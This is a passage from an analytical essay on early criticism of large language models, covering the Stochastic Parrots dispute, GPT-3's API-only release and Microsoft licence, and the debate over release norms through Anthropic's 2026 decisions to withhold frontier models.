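The draft's other two arguments concern meaning. People who read fluent text assume that somebody meant it. According to Bender and colleagues, a language model has no intentions and combines pieces of language by probability "without any reference to meaning", which makes it a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance). Gebru told The Markup that Bender coined the name. Fluency is dangerous because it hides mistakes. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and nothing in the translation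 indicated that it was wrong.

Researchers can make a similar mistake with benchmarks. Bender and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of understanding and showed that models had relied on those clues to do well. They also make a much stronger claim, that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning at all, because text contains the form of language without the things it refers to. The experiments cannot establish that claim for future models, because they only show that particular models took shortcuts.

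### The remedies and Jeff Dean's objection

The paper's main recommendation is that developers budget for documentation and collect only as much text as they can document. It also recommends judging models by their energy use as well as their test scores, involving the people a system might harm before building it, and holding a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. The limit on data is the most demanding of these recommendations, since it would have ruled out GPT-3 as OpenAI built it. It would make prejudice in the text easier to find but would not remove it.

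Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, wrote to staff that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", meaning recent work on making models more energy efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review, which had also read the draft, found 128 references in it, including several on efforts to reduce the size and computing costs of models and to measure their bias. The draft argued that these efforts had not been enough. It may still have missed relevant papers, but Dean's complaint about efficiency looks wrong, or at least overstated.

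Dean had a better case on bias. Even the published version of the paper says much more about measuring bias than about reducing it. It mentions retraining as a possible way to update a model's outlook but does not compare methods for doing so, which is a gap in a paper about how to respond to biased models. Filling that gap would probably not have changed the conclusion, since later tests on InstructGPT and ChatGPT found that retraining reduced one well-known bias without removing it. Dean also complained that Google had been given only a day to review the paper, but that was a complaint about procedure, and the conference still had its own review to carry out.

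VentureBeat's article first named Emily Denton as a coauthor and was corrected the next day to say Emily Bender. It listed seven authors for the draft: Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell, Ben Hutchinson, Mark Diaz, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Angelina McMillan-Major. MIT Technology Review counted six coauthors, four of them at Google, which fits that list if Gebru is excluded. The published paper names only four people, with Bender now listed first and Gebru as joint first author, followed by McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell. Hutchinson, Diaz and Prabhakaran are missing. VentureBeat wrote in April 2021 that two Google researchers "chose to keep their names on the paper", which implies that the others did not.

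### Harm without ill intent

That April article was mainly about *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google's DeepMind. VentureBeat wrote that the researchers had "discovered major flaws" in the output of models like GPT-3. This makes the paper sound like an experiment, when it is a discussion of what could go wrong and why. The article was right about the central point, that a language model can do harm even if neither its developer nor its user intends any.

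Kenton and colleagues trace such harm to misspecification, a gap between what designers want and what they tell the system to do through its training data and training process. OpenAI wanted a useful writing tool but trained GPT-3 to predict text from the internet, including prejudiced text. The results on Muslim names also fit this account, if the raters' judgements covered open prejudice better than indirect prejudice. Bender and colleagues put more of the blame on model size. Kenton and colleagues call the two papers complementary, but the difference affects the remedy, because a small model with badly chosen training data would have the same fault.

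VentureBeat also reported that language agents could help people with political motives incite violence. Kenton and colleagues list deliberate misuse among the important problems outside their paper's focus, so the article blurred a distinction the paper had drawn.

In June 2021, Johnson wrote a WIRED article about attempts to make text-generating AI less racist. Tech Newsday's *Researchers Try To Find Solutions To Racist Text-based AI* (2021) summarises the version on Ars Technica. Johnson reported that attempts to clean up a model can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Human judges may mark ordinary language as toxic because it differs from the way white people write, and a model that learns from their judgements then avoids or penalises that language. The researcher Jesse Dodge therefore preferred improving the training data to repairing the model afterwards.

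The article also covered new work at OpenAI, whose researchers had retrained GPT-3 on a small set of texts expressing chosen values. This had the greatest effect on the largest models, which complicates any simple case against larger models. Microsoft researchers had interviewed 12 technology workers and found that product teams had little idea how their language systems might fail. They wrote a guide to help teams plan for such errors early, similar to the pre-mortem that Bender and colleagues had proposed.

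### Which arguments have held up

The claim about understanding has held up worst. In December 2026, GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong that month, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. A model cannot have copied the answer to an open problem from its training text. In the topology case, a computer program checked the main proof, so fluent writing cannot have fooled the reader either.

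These results do not show that GPT-3 understood anything in 2020. Developers now train models in many ways besides predicting text, so the proofs also don't show what prediction alone could achieve. Some philosophers would add that proving a theorem is different from meaning something by a sentence. But if "parrot" means a system that can only recombine what it has read, the word no longer fits the best models. The worry that large models were leading research into a dead end also looks mistaken. The warning about benchmarks is still sound, and an open problem is a better test partly because it has no known answer that could leak into the training data.

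None of this bears on bias, where the critics were largely right. A system can be good at mathematics and still repeat stereotypes. *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases* examined 500,000 texts that five models, including GPT-4-era ChatGPT and Claude 2.0, wrote from prompts that did not specify anyone's identity. The models were hundreds to thousands of times more likely to leave out characters from minority groups or give them subordinate roles. Those models are now old, but more recently Radio Free's *Is AI Born Biased* (2026) described research from Oxford and the University of Kentucky in which ChatGPT rated Mississippi, the US state with the largest Black share of its population, as the laziest state, and African countries as the least intelligent. Asking for such ratings invites stereotypes, much as OpenAI's race prompts did, so the study shows that the associations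 are still there but not how often they affect ordinary answers.

The evidence that size itself causes bias is weaker. *Evaluating Stereotypical Biases and Implications for Fairness in Large Language Models* scored models on both good language and a lack of stereotypes, and proprietary models averaged 76.6% while open-source models averaged 62.5%. It suggests retraining with human feedback may explain the difference. Together with the large changes between GPT-3, InstructGPT and ChatGPT, this makes the choice of data and training look at least as important as parameter count.

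The argument about cost is harder to judge from 2020 figures. Training a model as good as GPT-2 has become hundreds of times cheaper, which helps researchers with little money. But developers can spend the savings on larger models, so cheaper training does not by itself reduce the energy they use.

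## Controlled access to GPT-3 and the later debate over release norms

### From the GPT-3 paper to the API

The GPT-3 paper of May 2020 contained no release plan. When VentureBeat asked OpenAI whether it would publish the full model or one of the seven smaller versions, which ranged from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, a spokesperson declined to comment. On 11 June, OpenAI opened a private test of its API to customers it had approved, with the first two months free. Early users included Reddit, the study app Quizlet and the Middlebury Institute, whose researchers had tested GPT-2 for extremist uses.

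OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the weights. The revenue would pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were large and expensive to run, so an API would make them more accessible to small businesses. Finally, an API would let OpenAI respond to misuse, so it felt "inherently safer" to begin with few users and add more over time.

The second reason is a good argument for offering an API, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't also publish the weights. It also doesn't apply to the seven smaller versions, which OpenAI never released. At two bytes per parameter, the 13-billion-parameter version takes up about 26 gigabytes, which would fit on a single high-end graphics processor from 2020. The risk of misuse isn't a convincing reason to withhold all seven either, because four were smaller than the full GPT-2, which anyone could already download.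 Revenue and the convenience of one policy for every size are likelier explanations.

The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI now wanted to sell technology it had once withheld for fear of misuse. The two positions are consistent, since a model may be too risky to give away but safe enough to rent out under supervision. But OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to choose an API, so outsiders could not tell how much each mattered. VentureBeat reported an estimate that GPT-3 cost more than $12 million to train, nearly 300 times Karpathy's estimate for GPT-2. A company that had spent that much had a strong motive to charge for the model, whatever it thought about the risks.

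### API access compared with staged release

Anyone could download each version of GPT-2 once OpenAI had published it. With GPT-3, OpenAI chose its customers and reviewed every application before it went live. The reviewers asked who would use the application, how risky it was and how open-ended it was. A tool that writes unlimited text in response to any prompt would suit a spammer, unlike one that only summarises documents. OpenAI considered an application safer if it limited length or topic, filtered content or had a person check the output. In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list but kept a list of banned content, which included spam, malware, deception and political campaigning. OpenAI therefore released GPT-3 in stages too, but each stage added users instead of a larger model.

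OpenAI could also withdraw access, and said it would cut off customers who used the API for harassment, radicalisation, spam or astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns), or whose products had too few safeguards. This is an advantage over publishing weights, but it works only when the company notices the abuse, and phishing emails sent in small numbers look much like ordinary business letters. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, adds that approved users can share their passwords and that some attacks on a model require only the ability to send it prompts.

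Honest customers can also lose access or face new conditions. The developers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, built it in 2019 on GPT-2, which they could use without anyone's permission. They later offered GPT-3 as a paid upgrade, then moved to a competing model after OpenAI changed its rules on generated content.

Weights are much more useful to researchers than API access because they allow them to examine a model's internal workings, train it further and repeat an experiment years later. Through an API, researchers can only send prompts and analyse the replies, although that is enough for many purposes. The tests that revealed GPT-3's bias against Muslims needed only prompts. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, used test scores to work out the undisclosed sizes of the models behind OpenAI's API.

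The larger problem in 2020 was getting access to GPT-3. OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme and admitted "a very limited number", giving priority to research on fairness and representation. Those were sensible topics, but the arrangement let a company decide who could examine its product and for what purpose. OpenAI has since retired the original GPT-3 models, so outsiders can no longer repeat the early experiments on them, though they can still download GPT-2.

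Anyone could build a business on GPT-2 without paying OpenAI, but GPT-3's customers had to pay for use once the free period ended. OpenAI's largest investor probably gained the most from this arrangement.

### The Microsoft licence

On 22 September 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services", and that API customers could carry on as before. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive in the headline of its own announcement, which OpenAI had not done. GeekWire reported that other companies could still use the model through the API but only Microsoft would have its code and the advances behind it, which is compatible with both descriptions.

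VentureBeat quoted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as saying the deal would help expand the company's cloud platform "in a way that democratizes AI technology". But according to *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI's GPT-3*, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, tweeted that the licence seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. MIT Technology Review complained that a lab meant to benefit humanity was now benefiting one of the world's richest companies.

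The licence probably did little to increase the risk of misuse, since it gave the model to one large company that had its own reasons to protect it. The objection to the licence was about power. Scott was right that more people would get to use GPT-3 through Microsoft's products, but they would not be able to alter the model itself. A university or a rival company could not get the access needed to do that on any terms, even if it had the hardware and expertise that OpenAI had said most organisations lacked.

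### The workshop of October 2020

On 14 October 2020, three weeks after the licence, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss what GPT-3 could do and how widespread use of such models would affect society. Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who wrote the resulting paper with two others, had spoken for OpenAI during the GPT-2 dispute.

According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, participants thought developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. They widely agreed that leading developers should use that time to set norms for the rest of the field. The paper left open who should have access to such models and on what conditions.

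GPT-2 fits the estimate well, since two students published their copy about six months after the announcement. For GPT-3, the estimate was about right for a rich competitor but much too short for everyone else. DeepMind trained its 280-billion-parameter Gopher model in November and December 2020, according to its later paper, six or seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It did not announce Gopher until December 2021, which showed that a competitor could catch up without outsiders knowing. The public could not download models of GPT-3's size until 2022.

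Asking leading developers to set the norms creates a conflict of interest. They know the most about the models, but they also profit from restricting access, so they are likely to favour norms that let them keep the weights and sell use of the models. Some participants were uneasy about leaving such choices to business. One thought that letting companies decide which jobs a language model should replace would probably have "adverse consequences".

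VentureBeat covered the paper in February 2021. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, drew on that report for an article that opens with the six-to-nine-month estimate, then covers bias, disinformation and lost jobs. It also reports that the participants disagreed about whether understanding matters. Some pointed out that people do many tasks with a mediocre or poor understanding of them. IndiaAI adds that Google had since released a model with a trillion parameters, but that count is not comparable with GPT-3's because Google's model used only a small part of its parameters for each word. The workshop paper called GPT-3 the largest *dense* model, meaning one that uses all its parameters every time.

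### Release norms after GPT-3

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and universities, issued recommendations on responsible publication in 2021, and Stanford researchers called for community norms on releasing large models in 2022. Neither effort led to a body that could set a standard. Developers were still making most release decisions themselves in 2023, when Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, reviewed the field for the AI company Hugging Face. In a survey of people who work on language processing, only about half thought that developers should be ethically responsible for misuse of a system they had released.

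Solaiman arranged the available methods on a scale from closed to open.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | A series of releases, with time between them for study | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | ChatGPT in 2022 |
| API | Use from within other software | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything used to make them | Meta's OPT-175B |
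| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

The scale has levels between "open" and "closed," but staged release does not fit on it very well because the other levels describe what people can get, not when they get it. GPT-2's staged release began in February 2019, and the full model could be downloaded by November. Solaiman handles this by placing each system according to its original release.

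Staged release also fails if the weights are leaked. In 2022 Stability AI planned to let people try its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

Solaiman found that restricted access to language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly more open, and stronger models, especially from large companies, were mostly more closed. Models were also becoming much more expensive and more valuable during these years, which gave companies a reason to keep them private even without concerns about fake news. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's decision in 2019 started the trend.

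In August 2025, OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, the company trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. The Middlebury researchers had used a similar method when they trained GPT-2 on extremist texts. This is the right kind of test for open weights because it measures what other people could train a model to do, as well as how the model behaves at release.

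### Withheld models in 2026

Comparisons with GPT-2 returned in 2026, when Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder described this as a repeat of OpenAI's move, but now with "real evidence on the table": thousands of security flaws that the model had found in operating systems and browsers. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes one case in which the model found a chain of Linux bugs that let it take complete control of a computer. Developers have since fixed them. Anthropic hoped that software companies, security researchers and governments could find and repair such weaknesses before the next generation of models reached the public.

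The case for delay is stronger here than it was for GPT-2. Later attackers can't use a repaired bug, so the delay has a lasting benefit, and people can count the repairs. In 2019 OpenAI hoped that the public would use the time to become a little more sceptical of what it read, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, but nobody could check whether that had happened. The limit that the 2020 workshop identified still applies. A delay helps only with the bugs that developers repair before someone else has a comparable model.

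The Decoder also writes that OpenAI declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", in quotation marks, but OpenAI's announcement did not contain those words and was much more tentative. The phrase more likely comes from the Guardian's headline on the day of the announcement, which said the program "may be too dangerous to release". The misquotation makes OpenAI's position look sillier than it was, and so makes every later decision to withhold a model look better by comparison.

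Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei had worked at OpenAI and co-authored both the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its frontier models, so the pause holds back the kind of supervised access that OpenAI had presented in 2020 as the safer alternative. Supervision alone is evidently no longer enough when a model can do serious harm before anyone notices.

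Pausing a model's release does not stop a company from using it internally or training the next one. Amodei announced modest steps to delay both. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger AI, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported the training delay for Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

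Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but not far enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right that many years are needed, release norms address only a small part of the danger, because they only govern who may use a finished model.

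Testing before release has meanwhile become more formal. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would have their systems tested internally and externally before release. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. Amodei now proposes further legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its principles, which include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The outside evaluators would be the biggest change, because in 2019 OpenAI chose the four institutions that studied GPT-2 and decided for itself what their findings meant for the release.

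### The influence of the coverage

There is little evidence that VentureBeat's reporting influenced any of this. IndiaAI's article comes closest to official use, but it is an explainer for general readers on a government website and set no policy. One reader saved VentureBeat's December 2020 article on Timnit Gebru the day after it appeared, to a feed about AI ethics and governance on a bookmarking site at Harvard. An online encyclopedia's entry on GPT-2 cites Johnson's August 2019 article, but only for the date and size of the third release. The entry relies on The Verge for the dispute over withholding the model, including Anandkumar's criticism. The Verge had published its account a day before Johnson's newsletter.

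Other outlets reported much of the same material. Stanford HAI published a summary of the workshop on 5 February 2021, and BigDATAwire's *AI Experts Discuss Implications of GPT-3* (2021) followed on 23 February. A policymaker could have learned of the six-to-nine-month estimate from any of them or from the paper. In covering the argument over the Microsoft licence, GeekWire and the legal technology site that reported Musk's tweet both quoted MIT Technology Review.

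Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, because officials and engineers can be influenced by an article they never mention. When OpenAI launched the API, it felt a need to explain how its plans fitted with what it had said about GPT-2, so the earlier criticism had some effect on how the company defended itself. But that criticism came from many sources, and cost, revenue and control are enough to explain why OpenAI chose an API.

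VentureBeat covered this debate early. Johnson's February 2019 newsletter mentioned two alternatives to full publication that were unusual then and later became common. One was access for vetted researchers and companies, which is how the GPT-3 API began. The other was the Responsible AI Licenses, which the developers of BLOOM and Stable Diffusion adopted in 2022. Both ideas came from the people Johnson was reporting on, who were already working on them, and nothing suggests that VentureBeat's coverage shaped the outcome.
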